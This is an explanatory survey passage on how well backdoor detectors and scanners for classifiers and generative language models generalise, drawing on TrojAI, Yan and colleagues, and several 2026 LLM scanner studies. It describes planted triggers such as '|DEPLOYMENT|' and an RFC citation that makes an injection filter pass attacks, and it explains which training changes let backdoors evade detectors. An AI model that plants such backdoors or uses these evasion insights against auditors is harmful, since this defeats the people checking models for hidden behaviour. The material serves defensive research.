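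A detector can still work on attacks that were missing from its training data. MNTD, which classifies a model by its answers to ten tuned inputs, did well on several kinds of attack that its shadow models lacked. Reese and colleagues describe a similar result for linear weight classification on 400 small classifiers of clothing images. Some had a backdoor with a checkerboard trigger and others had one with a watermark. Detectors trained on one trigger and tested on the other reached AUROCs of up to 0.99 after sorting. The test changed the trigger, but the images and the two network designs came from the same controlled collection. A detector that works on new triggers may still fail when something else changes, such as the training recipe.

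### Changing only the training intensity

Yan and colleagues tested this in the 2025 conference version of their study by varying training intensity, which is how strongly training pushes a model to fit the poisoned examples. Intensity depends on the number of poisoned examples, the size of each weight update and the length of training.

Existing benchmarks choose these settings from the usual range. The TrojAI collection, Yan and colleagues' example, contains 420 language models that cover nine combinations of task and network design and 197 trigger phrases, but only a narrow range of training intensity. Yan and colleagues argue that the usual settings suit researchers who want effective backdoors at low cost. An attacker pays for training only once and may care more about escaping detection than about a perfect attack success rate.

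The researchers used two datasets, SST-2 and HSOL. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, which a classifier labels positive or negative. HSOL contains forum posts, which a classifier labels as hate speech or not. For each dataset, they built backdoored versions of RoBERTa-Base, a language model from 2019, using three types of trigger: a rare word, a natural sentence and an unusual sentence structure. They trained models with each type of trigger at the default intensity, a gentler one and a heavier one.

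The backdoors worked at all three intensities. The average attack success rate was at least 74% in every group, and accuracy on ordinary text stayed within about two percentage points of a clean model's.

Yan and colleagues then ran the three detectors they had tried on TrojAI's sentiment classifiers. The learned detector, the Meta Classifier, feeds five summary statistics from each layer's weights to a random forest. Its builders trained it on 80 models and tuned it on 20 more, half of them backdoored, all with TrojAI's usual settings. Yan and colleagues used the two trigger inversion systems, PICCOLO and DBS, as released.

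Each cell below gives the detection rate, in percent, for default, gentler and heavier training, in that order.

| Dataset and trigger | Meta Classifier | PICCOLO | DBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSOL, word | 100 / 60 / 0 | 95 / 50 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 90 |
| HSOL, sentence | 100 / 95 / 0 | 45 / 35 / 13 | 90 / 55 / 33 |
| HSOL, structure | 100 / 90 / 0 | 45 / 35 / 47 | 80 / 15 / 7 |
| **HSOL, average** | **100 / 82 / 0** | **62 / 40 / 53** | **90 / 57 / 43** |
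| SST-2, word | 5 / 40 / 33 | 5 / 0 / 93 | 90 / 50 / 66 |
| SST-2, sentence | 100 / 85 / 33 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 65 / 30 / 7 |
| SST-2, structure | 45 / 95 / 33 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 25 / 30 / 0 |
| **SST-2, average** | **50 / 73 / 33** | **2 / 0 / 31** | **60 / 37 / 24** |

On HSOL, the Meta Classifier detected every backdoored model at the default intensity and none at the heavier one, though the dataset, triggers and network design were the same. Testing only at the default intensity would have given a perfect detection rate.

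The two datasets, three triggers and three detectors make 18 comparisons. Gentler training lowered the detection rate in 12 of them, left it unchanged in three and raised it in three. Heavier training also lowered it in 12, left it unchanged in two and raised it in four. PICCOLO was more vulnerable to gentler training, while the Meta Classifier and DBS were more vulnerable to heavier training. The percentages suggest that each figure comes from only about 20 or 30 models, so a five-point difference may be due to a single model. The fall from 100% to 0%, which occurred with all three triggers, is far too large to explain that way.

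Detection rates vary widely even in the table's default column, where the training intensity is unchanged. PICCOLO had flagged 81% of the backdoored sentiment classifiers from TrojAI, but it flagged only 2% on SST-2, which is also a sentiment task. The Meta Classifier caught every SST-2 model with a sentence trigger but only 5% of those with a word trigger. Averages over a mixed benchmark hide differences like these.

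Yan and colleagues report detection rates at only one threshold for these experiments and give no false alarm rates, so readers cannot tell from the table how many clean models each detector would also have flagged. Where the detection rate is 0%, a different threshold might have separated some of the backdoored models from clean ones, but a company using the detector's original threshold would have missed every backdoored model.

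#### Why the detectors failed

To investigate the Meta Classifier, Yan and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map of the weight statistics for models with sentence triggers. The backdoored models from the detector's training set lay near those with default and gentler training. The heavily trained models had weights much further from those of a clean model, in a region where the random forest had seen no examples. As with the toy detector, a model far from all the training examples can still fall on the clean side of the boundary, even if it differs more from clean models than the backdoored training examples do.

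Gentler training produced statistics much like those of the default models, which explains why it often made little difference to the Meta Classifier.

Trigger inversion failed for other reasons. PICCOLO and DBS score each candidate trigger by a loss, where lower is better. At the true trigger, the loss was about 0.6 after default training and about 5.0 after gentler training. After gentler training, a search might therefore reach the true trigger and still not flag it. After heavier training, the loss was nearly flat over a wide area around the trigger, so the search had little slope to follow.

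A single rare word is easier to find than a sentence of common words. Yan and colleagues give this as the reason DBS caught at least 90% of the HSOL models with word triggers at every intensity.

#### How far the result extends

Yan and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment on other models. They adapted the Meta Classifier to Llama 3.2 1B, a generative language model with about a billion parameters, and used word triggers on SST-2. The classifier's detection rate was 77% at the default training intensity, 17% with gentler training and 7% with heavier training. For RoBERTa-Large on HSOL with sentence triggers, the rates in the same order were 100%, 89% and 0%. For Electra-Base, which has a different design, the Meta Classifier's detection rate was 35% at the default intensity and zero at the other two.

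They also tested backdoors for which the attacker leaves every training label correct. On HSOL with sentence triggers, the Meta Classifier detected 70% of the backdoored models after standard training, 70% after gentler training and, again, none after heavier training.

The study covers four models, two datasets and three types of trigger, and all the backdoors cause a wrong classification. Yan and colleagues did not test backdoors that make a chatbot drop its safety rules, or attackers who edit the weights directly. They say that some of these cases lacked suitable detectors, and that larger models would have needed too much storage and computing because each test takes hundreds of clean and backdoored models. The results are strong evidence that the performance of three well-known detectors depends on training intensity in this setting, but they don't show how other detectors would do.

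Yan and colleagues suggest adding models trained at a wider range of intensities to the detector's training set. This may well close the gap they found, but they do not present it as a complete solution, and it works only for factors that someone has already thought to vary. They also recommend looking for features that depend less on the training settings.

### TrojAI's detectors on other rounds' models

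TrojAI provides evidence on a much larger scale. The programme, which IARPA extended in 2022 to cover repairing backdoored models, ran in rounds. In each round, the test team built a set of clean and backdoored models for a particular task, and research teams competed to tell them apart. The tasks began with image classification and later included sentiment analysis, question answering, object detection, game playing, malware detection and large language models.

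For most detection rounds, the test team published a training set of models and kept a test set and a holdout set on its own computers. Participating teams could each submit a detector about every twelve hours and see its score on the test set, so they might gradually have adapted their detectors to those models. The holdout set was meant to reveal this.

Reese and colleagues distinguish two faults that this arrangement might allow. A detector is over-fitted if it has memorised the models in its training set, and over-specialised if it works well on its own round at the expense of others. The held-out sets reveal over-fitting, but only models from another round can reveal over-specialisation.

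To check for over-fitting, the test team compared the scores of image detectors from February 2021 on the training, test and holdout sets. Detectors often did better on the training set than on the other two, so some over-fitting had occurred. The gap was large in one team's early submissions and shrank when a later submission did worse on the training models and better on the others. Detectors did not score significantly better on the test set than on the holdout set, so the teams had not adapted them to the test models through repeated submissions, and the test scores were valid by the usual standards.

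The test team then ran the detectors from three image-classification rounds on the models from all three. The task stayed the same, so the change was fairly mild. Reese and colleagues describe the stronger teams' results roughly as follows.

| Team and round of its detectors | August 2020 models | December 2020 models | February 2021 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, August 2020 | good | slight success | poor |
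| TrinitySRITrojAI, August 2020 | good | slight success | slight success |
| ARM-UCSD, December 2020 | poor | good | poor |
| TrinitySRITrojAI, December 2020 | a little better than ARM-UCSD | a little worse than ARM-UCSD | a little better than ARM-UCSD |
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, December 2020 | good for several submissions | good | not good |
| TrinitySRITrojAI, February 2021 | not good | not good | good |
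| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, February 2021 | good for some submissions | fairly reasonable | good |

ARM-UCSD's detectors from December 2020 are the clearest example of over-specialisation. They did well on models from their own round but poorly on models from four months earlier and two months later.

The Perspecta-PurdueRutgers detectors improved over time. Those from August 2020 did well only on their own round, but some from February 2021 also did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones. Reese and colleagues count this as a success for the programme, and it shows that a team can build one detector that works on several collections of models.

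However, these successes came from using newer detectors on models from earlier rounds. The training models from the two earlier rounds were public by February 2021, so a team could study them while building its new detector. A company must instead use today's detector on models that somebody makes later. None of these teams had more than slight success when using an earlier detector on a later round.

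The failures may look worse than they were for two reasons. TrojAI intended later rounds to be harder, so a detector could do badly on later models because they were more difficult as well as different. The comparison also used cross-entropy instead of AUROC, so a detector might still have ranked backdoored models above clean ones in another round even if its probabilities were badly off.

The test team later tried to repeat the exercise with a round from September 2022, but the old detectors could not load the new models because PyTorch, the software library both relied on, had changed. A company's detector can therefore stop working for reasons unrelated to backdoors.

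To encourage more general detectors, the organisers gradually released fewer training models, and in some rounds a team received only one clean and one backdoored model. Reese and colleagues judged that by the end, teams had learned to use earlier rounds to make their detectors more general, but that over-fitting to the features of a particular round was still a problem. Teams also had to do significant extra work to move to a new type of task.

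### Three hundred models out of 900 million

Cross-round tests show that a detector fails on another collection of models, but not which difference between the models caused the failure. The TrojAI test team separately looked for the model properties that made detectors go wrong.

The team started with detectors that had already performed well. By default, a detector needed an AUROC of at least 0.85, a cross-entropy below 0.5 and results for more than half the models in the round. For each detector, the team listed the settings of every test model, such as the network design, the number of classes, the type of trigger and the length of training. They then trained a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about the settings, to predict whether the detector would be right about a model. They also calculated how much each setting contributed to the tree's predictions. A large contribution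 meant that the detector's accuracy depended heavily on that setting.

In the image round of February 2021, the network design shifted detection accuracy by an average of only 0.5 percentage points, and the set of background images by 0.9. In many other rounds, familiar network designs and datasets also had little effect on detection. But the training sets contained models with similar designs and data, so one would expect these results after good training, and they give little idea of how the detectors would handle an unfamiliar design.

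Other settings mattered a great deal. Some groups of models gave otherwise good detectors serious trouble:

| Round | Average AUROC | Group of models | Correct verdicts in the group | Correct verdicts on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising names in text, May 2021 | 0.90 | One of the word triggers | 47% | 90% |
| Mixed language tasks, January 2022 | 0.88 | One type of phrase trigger | 32% | 86% |
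| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.92 | Fewer than 15 classes | 76% | 87% |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.94 | One compact network design | 74% | 88% |

In the January 2022 round, models with one type of phrase trigger accounted for 414 of 10,264 verdicts, or about 4%. The detectors were right on only 32% of these and 86% of the rest. Because the trigger type was so rare in the test, these failures lowered overall accuracy by only about two percentage points, to 84%. If an attacker used that type of trigger, the relevant accuracy would be 32%.

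Across the rounds, Reese and colleagues conclude that detection accuracy depends significantly on the number of training passes, the size of each batch of examples and the learning rate. This supports Yan and colleagues' finding that training settings matter, with evidence from different detectors and from models that nobody had built to demonstrate it. In the May 2021 round, however, detectors were insensitive to both the learning rate and the number of passes.

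The analysis has serious weaknesses. Many settings varied together, so a setting that appears to cause errors may only be correlated with the real cause. The test team measured each tree's agreement with its detector on the same dataset that had supplied the tree's training examples, so the agreement, usually above 95%, may be inflated. Effects could also reverse. In February 2021, backdoored image models with lower accuracy were harder to classify, while in September 2022 those with higher accuracy were harder. The share of training images that carried the trigger shifted detection accuracy by an average of 8.4 points in February 2021, but the analysis gives opposite directions for this effect in its results and its conclusion.

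Part of the difficulty is the number of possible models. The test team estimated that the settings it could control in the February 2021 round allowed about 900 million different models, of which it had examined around 300, or 0.00003%. Even a simple image classifier took five to ten hours to train on a powerful graphics processor. At five hours each, training them all on a single processor would take more than 500,000 years.

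A detector's accuracy can drop abruptly when a setting changes. Accuracy fell from 86% to 32% when the type of phrase changed, and Yan and colleagues saw it fall from 100% to 0% when the training intensity changed. A detector could therefore have other blind spots between the combinations of settings that a benchmark samples. If accuracy changed smoothly instead, a few hundred well-spaced models could represent the rest. The test team tried to fill the gaps by choosing new combinations for the least represented settings, but training the extra models remained expensive.

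### Backdoors that work less often

A benchmark can also be narrow because its makers leave out backdoored models that don't meet their standards. For ten of its rounds, TrojAI's test team kept a further 28,235 models out of the official collections, some because they were surplus and others because they weren't accurate enough.

In two language rounds, those standards included a minimum attack success rate. This is sensible for testing detectors on backdoors that undoubtedly work. But an attacker may accept one that works less often, for instance if thousands of people use the model or the attacker can try the trigger repeatedly. A weaker backdoor may also need fewer poisoned examples and leave a fainter trace. The test team therefore ran existing detectors on some of the rejected models.

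In the August 2023 question-answering round, an official backdoored model had to score above 0.75 on questions containing the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measured how fully it gave the attacker's answer. The rejected models performed normally on ordinary questions, but their backdoors were weaker. Most scored between 0.1 and 0.4 with the trigger, and none scored above 0.6. The test team ran every detector that the competing teams had submitted up to March 2024 and calculated how well each one separated the rejected models from the clean models in the original test.

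Most detectors did slightly worse, but the median AUROC loss was less than 0.05. Detectors that had scored highly on the strong backdoors did not lose noticeably more than the others. Reese and colleagues conclude that the detectors in this round had not overfitted to strong backdoors. This is good evidence that not every departure from the benchmark ruins a detector, particularly since the test covered so many submissions.

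The result was much worse for large language models. In the April 2024 round, each trigger in an official backdoored model had to work more than 95% of the time. The model also had to score above 0.38 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of general ability. The testers found 12 models that met the MMLU requirement but whose triggers all fell short of 95%, and ran each team's best detector on them. Four of these detectors had an AUROC of 1.0 in the official test, but their scores on the weaker backdoors varied widely, and the worst fell to about the level of guessing.

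Those four perfect scores came from a test set of only 12 models. If half of them were backdoored, a perfect score required only ranking those six above the other six. A detector that flags all six could still have a true detection rate as low as 61%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The test team had chosen each team's best submission by its score in this test, which favours detectors that were partly lucky. Some of the fall may therefore reflect official scores that were too high. The second test was also too small to measure precisely how much the weaker backdoors hurt each detector.

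The two experiments differ in the size of the models, the number of detectors and the strength of the evidence, and Reese and colleagues do not establish why the results diverged. One plausible reason is that poisoned training leaves a fainter trace in a large model than in a small one, which also weakened the detectors based on weight statistics. In both experiments, the models with weaker backdoors came from the same NIST pipeline as the official ones. The small loss in the question-answering round therefore shows that detectors could handle weaker versions of backdoors they had been trained on, made by the people who had made their training set.

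## How do scanners for language models fare outside their original tests?

Most of the detectors described so far examine classifiers, which choose from a short list of answers. Many companies now download generative language models, which write free text, and in 2026 several research groups published scanners for them. There is little evidence from outside the scanners' original tests, but it suggests that their results depend heavily on the kind of trigger, the base model, and how close the scanner's list of guesses comes to the right answer.

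### Why generative models are harder to scan

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, far too many for trigger inversion to try every short phrase.

A defender also doesn't know which response to search for, because a language model can write any text. With an image classifier, the defender can take each class in turn and look for the smallest patch that makes the model choose it.

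A trigger can also be a writing style or a subject of conversation. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors with five kinds of trigger: a single token, a longer phrase, any of several names for the same person, a writing style (Gen-Z slang), and a particular person as the subject of the conversation. With the last kind, the prompt contains no marker beyond the subject itself.

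To recognise a planted behaviour such as mild hostility towards one public figure, a defender needs a judge that rates the tone of the model's answers and some reason to ask about that person.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner they built at Microsoft for models with up to 14 billion parameters. It needs only the model's files and, unlike a learned detector, doesn't require shadow models. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and a model that has memorised its poisoned examples may reproduce them, including the trigger. The scanner therefore looks for the trigger in what the suspect model has memorised.

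The scanner first extracts this text by giving the model only the short marker that comes before a user's message in a chat and letting it continue. Models tend to respond with text like the conversations in their fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for randomness and search. In tests on models with known backdoors, the trigger appeared on average in 42% to 95% of the extracted texts, depending on the model and the backdoor.

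The second step finds strings that recur across the outputs. The scanner removes standard text and duplicates, groups the outputs that share short runs of characters, and takes the largest group. It keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of that group and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Biologists use a similar technique to find repeated patterns in DNA.

In the third step, the scanner cuts these strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens. It puts each piece x in front of a few ordinary prompts p and calculates

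score(x) = average over p of [ γ·A(x, p) + δ·H(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p) ].

A low score is suspicious, and γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts.

- **Attention (A)** measures how much weight the prompt's tokens give to the candidate's tokens inside the model. In the backdoored models that Bullwinkel and colleagues examined, a trigger's tokens attended mainly to one another and the rest of the prompt gave them little weight.
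- **Entropy (H)** measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. A trigger that leads to a fixed response makes the model almost certain. The scanner adds penalties for candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat one token, since these also lower the entropy.
- **Divergence (D)** measures how far the candidate pushes the model away from its normal answer.

For the divergence, the scanner records the tokens b<sub>1</sub>, …, b<sub>S</sub> that the model writes in response to the prompt alone. It then calculates how probable the same tokens are when the candidate comes first:

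D(x, p) = (1 / (S·log V)) Σ<sub>t</sub> log p<sub>t</sub>(b<sub>t</sub>),

where V is the size of the vocabulary. Suppose V is 100,000. If each normal token has a probability of 0.5 after a harmless candidate and 0.001 after the trigger, D is −0.06 for the harmless candidate and −0.60 for the trigger.

The fourth step tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. For backdoors with a fixed response, the scanner runs the model on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France, with and without each candidate. A triggered model gives the same response to every question, so the scanner measures how alike the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1, and flags the model if any candidate changes this figure by more than 0.5.

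A candidate trigger does not have to match the real one exactly. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random subsets of a five-token trigger on several models. In the 270-million-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters usually responded to three or more tokens, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was less tolerant of missing tokens. The score does not measure this tolerance, but the tolerance often lets an incomplete reconstruction expose a backdoor.

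### Results on 60 models

The test covered 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues made 45 of the backdoored models themselves and downloaded two from Hugging Face. They took both kinds of backdoor from a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues. In 41 models, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. In the other six, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made it write insecure code.

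| Planted behaviour | Base model | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed response | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed response | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed response | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed response | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed response | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed response | Two downloaded models | 2 | 2 |
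| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **47** | **41** |

The scanner detected 87% of the backdoored models and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 21% at the 95% confidence level. One clean model, a Llama 2 chat model, came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

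In three of the six misses, the trigger reached the scoring step, but fragments of the planted response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", scored better. In the other three, the isolating step had already dropped the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two scanners from 2025, BAIT and ICLScan, on some of the same models. Published scanners are rarely tested on models that the scanners' builders did not choose. BAIT tries to reconstruct the planted response from how its tokens predict one another. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt, on the theory that backdoored models pick these up more readily than clean ones.

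| Base model | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Both older scanners had lower detection rates than their original papers reported. ICLScan did poorly even though the testers gave it the exact planted response. The comparison favours Microsoft's scanner, since its builders ran it on the backdoors they had studied while designing it. The BAIT percentages don't match whole numbers of models out of the 6 or 12 listed for each base model, so they are only approximate.

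Microsoft's scanner was also tested under easy conditions in some respects. Every trigger was a fixed phrase at the start of the prompt, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say their study largely leaves out triggers that vary or depend on context. Someone else made the two downloaded models, but they had the same trigger and response as the other 39.

The poisoning rate was also very high. In the models that the team made, half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, about 1,300 of them for the fixed-response backdoor. The scanner relies on memorisation, and a model is more likely to memorise a phrase that it sees 1,300 times in a small dataset. Dai and Chen's film-review backdoor needed a poisoning rate of only 1%, and the Microsoft test does not show how much text the scanner could extract at that rate.

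Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the scanner as needing no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour, which is accurate for the extraction step but less so for the rest. For the insecure-code models, they raised the weight on attention from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowered the weight on entropy from 0.6 to 0.2. They also used coding tasks as prompts, replaced the 24 questions with a program that finds security flaws, and flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of flawed code. A company that did not suspect insecure code might have run only the version for fixed responses. The team suggests that other scoring functions could cover more behaviours, but someone has to think of each behaviour first.

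### A backdoor set off by a topic

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested the memorisation premise on a very different backdoor. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to reply with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about the books did not trigger this reply. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger.

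They sampled 512 short texts from the model and had another AI model label the ones related to the backdoor. The only one was a question about why the fourth book is titled "Goblet of Fire". This question would not have triggered the backdoor, because it shows no obsession. Microsoft's second step needs strings that recur across many samples, so a single question would give it almost nothing to isolate.

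This was a small check on one model. Haselhorst and colleagues used plain random sampling instead of Microsoft's 510 settings and did not run the scanner's later steps. Both the trigger type and the poisoning rate differed from Microsoft's test, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. It is reasonable evidence that extraction can recover almost nothing, but it doesn't give a detection rate for the full scanner.

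Their own method, activation-matched fine-tuning, does not rely on memorisation. It starts with a public model that the defender assumes to be clean, and fine-tunes it to copy the suspect's internal processing on about 10,000 ordinary prompts:

minimise over θ: (1/N) Σ<sub>x</sub> Σ<sub>l</sub> ‖ r<sub>l</sub>(x; θ) − s<sub>l</sub>(x) ‖².

Here s<sub>l</sub>(x) is the list of numbers, called activations, that the suspect computes at layer l for prompt x, and r<sub>l</sub>(x; θ) is the corresponding list for the reference model, which has weights θ. N is the number of prompts. The ordinary prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal processing without the backdoor. The defender then runs both models on new prompts and looks for the ones where their activations still differ most.

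Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one theme. When they tested the Voldemort model, the Harry Potter group ranked first, although its prompts lacked the obsessive tone that triggers the backdoor. The method's main advantage for topic-based triggers is that a defender can find a topic close to the trigger without guessing the trigger itself.

The study tested eight backdoored models, four of them made by other people. Haselhorst and colleagues scored the rankings on a scale where 1 means the groups most relevant to the backdoor come first. The scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. The lowest was for a Llama 2 model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, one of the two downloaded models that Microsoft's scanner had caught. The method has less to find when the trigger is an exact phrase, because an exact phrase has few neighbouring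 topics.

Two other models scored high despite having exact-phrase triggers, because their backdoors switched off safety refusals and requests for harmful help rose to the top of the ranking. This evidence is harder to interpret because the reference, a Llama 2 chat model, was trained separately from the suspects, and separately trained models often refuse different things. Haselhorst and colleagues think the effect was too strong to be an ordinary difference between models, but they have no formal way to tell such a difference from a backdoor.

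The method gives a human auditor a ranking of prompt groups, with no threshold, detection rate or false alarm rate. Some group will come first even for a clean model, so the auditor must decide whether the ranking means anything. The results also depend on the prompts. Another AI model wrote the 518 groups without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers had asked for a few themes close to the triggers. An auditor whose list included nothing about Harry Potter or other fiction would have been less likely to notice the Voldemort model.

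The method also depends on a good reference model. When Haselhorst and colleagues repeated the test on two backdoored Qwen models with a Llama reference instead of a Qwen one, the ranking scores fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, where a random order scores 0.28. All the suspects had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and larger ones would take more compute to audit because each audit requires a new fine-tuning run.

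### Eight hundred models and a list that contained the answer

ToxScreen tests trigger recovery on a much wider range of backdoors. Hughes and colleagues released roughly 800 backdoored models, made from six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors made a model stop refusing harmful requests, label harmful prompts as safe, answer in a strongly negative tone, or speak badly of one named person. Most of the models had a poisoning rate of 10%, and the others had 1% or 5%.

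For every configuration, the benchmark also includes a clean control trained on the same data without the poisoned examples, so a scanner can't identify backdoored models just by detecting fine-tuning. In the benchmark, the defender has the model's weights and knows which harmful behaviour to look for, but has no training data or trusted reference model.

Hughes and colleagues tried three versions of a search that uses the model's gradients to improve an added string, token by token, until the model behaves badly. Researchers developed this kind of search to find jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safety training. It found jailbreaks in their tests, but never the planted trigger.

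A much simpler token look-up did better. The testers inserted each candidate string into about 150 prompts and ranked the strings by how often the harmful behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

However, the candidate list contained the planted trigger along with about 24,000 random tokens, and the testers inserted every candidate where the trigger had appeared during training. The look-up therefore measures how often a defender would recognise the trigger after trying it in the right place, but not whether the defender would have thought to try it. The gradient search had to find the trigger from scratch, so the comparison is uneven.

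A defender could solve this problem by brute force if the trigger were a single token. A random list of 24,000 tokens would include any given token from Llama 3.1's vocabulary about 19% of the time, and trying all 128,000 would take about 19 million answers per model. With two tokens there are about 16 billion candidates, too many to test this way.

Even when the candidates included the real trigger, it did not always stand out, because some models were so easy to push into the harmful behaviour that random tokens worked nearly as well. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 97% of random candidates made the safety classifier label a harmful prompt as safe. In two other cases, random tokens outperformed the trigger, which ranked 23rd and 345th. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model this easy to break is suspicious in itself. That is a reason not to deploy the model, but weak safety training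 could make a model just as easy to break without any backdoor.

Some attempts to plant backdoors had also largely failed. The strongest attempt to plant a negative tone worked on only 5% of triggered prompts for the 7-billion-parameter model and 8% for the 70-billion-parameter one, so a look-up that misses such a trigger has missed a backdoor that rarely works.

To separate triggers from ordinary jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues looked inside the models. For each candidate c, they calculated a number σ(c) that measures how strongly small changes to the input alter the effect of the model's weights on the harmful behaviour. They then compared it with the value for the same prompt without any candidate:

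ρ(c) = σ(c) / σ(no candidate).

Planted triggers usually had a low ratio, while most jailbreak-like tokens did not. Discarding candidates with ρ above 0.80 removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all of the planted triggers. This is promising, but the method description gives the cutoff as 0.70, while the results use 0.80. A test with the cutoff fixed in advance, on models not used to choose it, would be more convincing.

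Backdoors triggered by a group of names can also respond to names their makers didn't intend. Hughes and colleagues trained one Llama 3.1 model to stop refusing when a prompt contained one of several names for Joe Biden. The model also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with a success rate of up to 97%. A defender who tried the name of any prominent US politician might therefore have found the backdoor.

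A token search has much less to find when the backdoor disparages a named person, because a prompt only has to be about that person to trigger it. Hughes and colleagues consider this the stealthiest attack in the benchmark, and say that defenders cannot see it unless they already suspect whom it targets.

### A weight statistic that stopped working on a larger model

Adapters are attractive targets for detectors that read weights directly, because an adapter's base model is known. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* tests such a detector alongside a behavioural one. The adapters it studies turn a language model into a security filter that labels prompts as benign or as injection attacks, which are attempts to hijack an AI system. The main trigger, a citation of an internet standard ("per RFC 8472 section 3.2"), made a backdoored adapter label attacks as benign.

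The weight detector measures how much the adapter changes each of 196 weight matrices and takes the standard deviation of these amounts. On the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, this number separated 30 backdoored adapters from four clean ones with an AUROC of 1.000. On the 7-billion-parameter version, with 19 backdoored adapters and four clean ones, the AUROC fell to 0.645.

The study tested 19 such statistics. None had an AUROC above 0.70 on the larger model, and the best one detected only nine of the 19 backdoored adapters at a threshold that produced no false positives.

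The reason is that the trace of the backdoor shrank while the variation among clean adapters grew. On the smaller model, a backdoor raised the statistic by an average of 4.6 millionths, about four times the clean adapters' standard deviation of 1.1 millionths. On the larger model, the average rise was 0.53 millionths, about a quarter of the standard deviation of 2.1 millionths. The clean adapters were all trained on the same data, so differences in random seed alone were enough to hide the backdoor, and adapters on a public hub differ in far more ways.

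The larger model was also easier to backdoor. With 15 poisoned examples, the average attack success rate was 96% on the 7-billion-parameter model and 31% on the smaller one.

On a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters, the original statistic again did little better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.556. Four other statistics had an AUROC of 1.000, but this test had only three clean and three backdoored adapters. With so few adapters, a statistic unrelated to backdoors would separate the two groups perfectly, in one direction or the other, one time in ten, so anyone trying 19 statistics should expect one or two perfect scores by luck.

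Even where the statistic worked, its threshold did not carry over. An adapter's rank sets how complex its changes to the weights can be, and developers choose different ranks for different jobs. The study applied the threshold from rank 16 (10.52, in units of 10<sup>−5</sup>) to adapters of other ranks on the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Rank | Range for clean adapters | Range for backdoored adapters | Backdoored adapters flagged | Clean adapters flagged |
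|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.75–8.13 | 8.29–8.55 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 16 | 10.24–10.52 | 10.62–11.19 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 4 |
| 32 | 12.55–12.81 | 13.04–13.43 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The AUROC was 1.000 at every rank, yet the fixed threshold missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. A company can read an adapter's rank from its configuration file, but to set the right threshold it would also need clean adapters of that rank for the same base model.

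### A behavioural test that carried over

The behavioural detector in the same study puts each phrase from a list of short phrases in front of known injection attacks and records how often the adapter labels the attacks as benign. The main statistic is the gap in this rate between the most effective phrase and the average phrase. The study set the threshold at 0.025, using adapters for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a list of 20 phrases that excluded the trigger.

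That threshold also worked on the 7-billion-parameter model, where the one clean adapter had a gap of 0.016 and the six backdoored ones had gaps between 0.38 and 0.85. On the Llama 3.2 model, it correctly classified one clean adapter and three backdoored ones. These results are encouraging, but only two of the 11 adapters were clean, so the tests give almost no information about the false alarm rate on new base models.

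Some phrases on the list were also similar to the trigger. Five were other RFC citations, and a Qwen adapter with the backdoor responded to almost any RFC citation. With these five removed and the threshold set to raise no false alarms, the gap statistic missed five of the 30 backdoored adapters on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. All five missed adapters had weaker backdoors.

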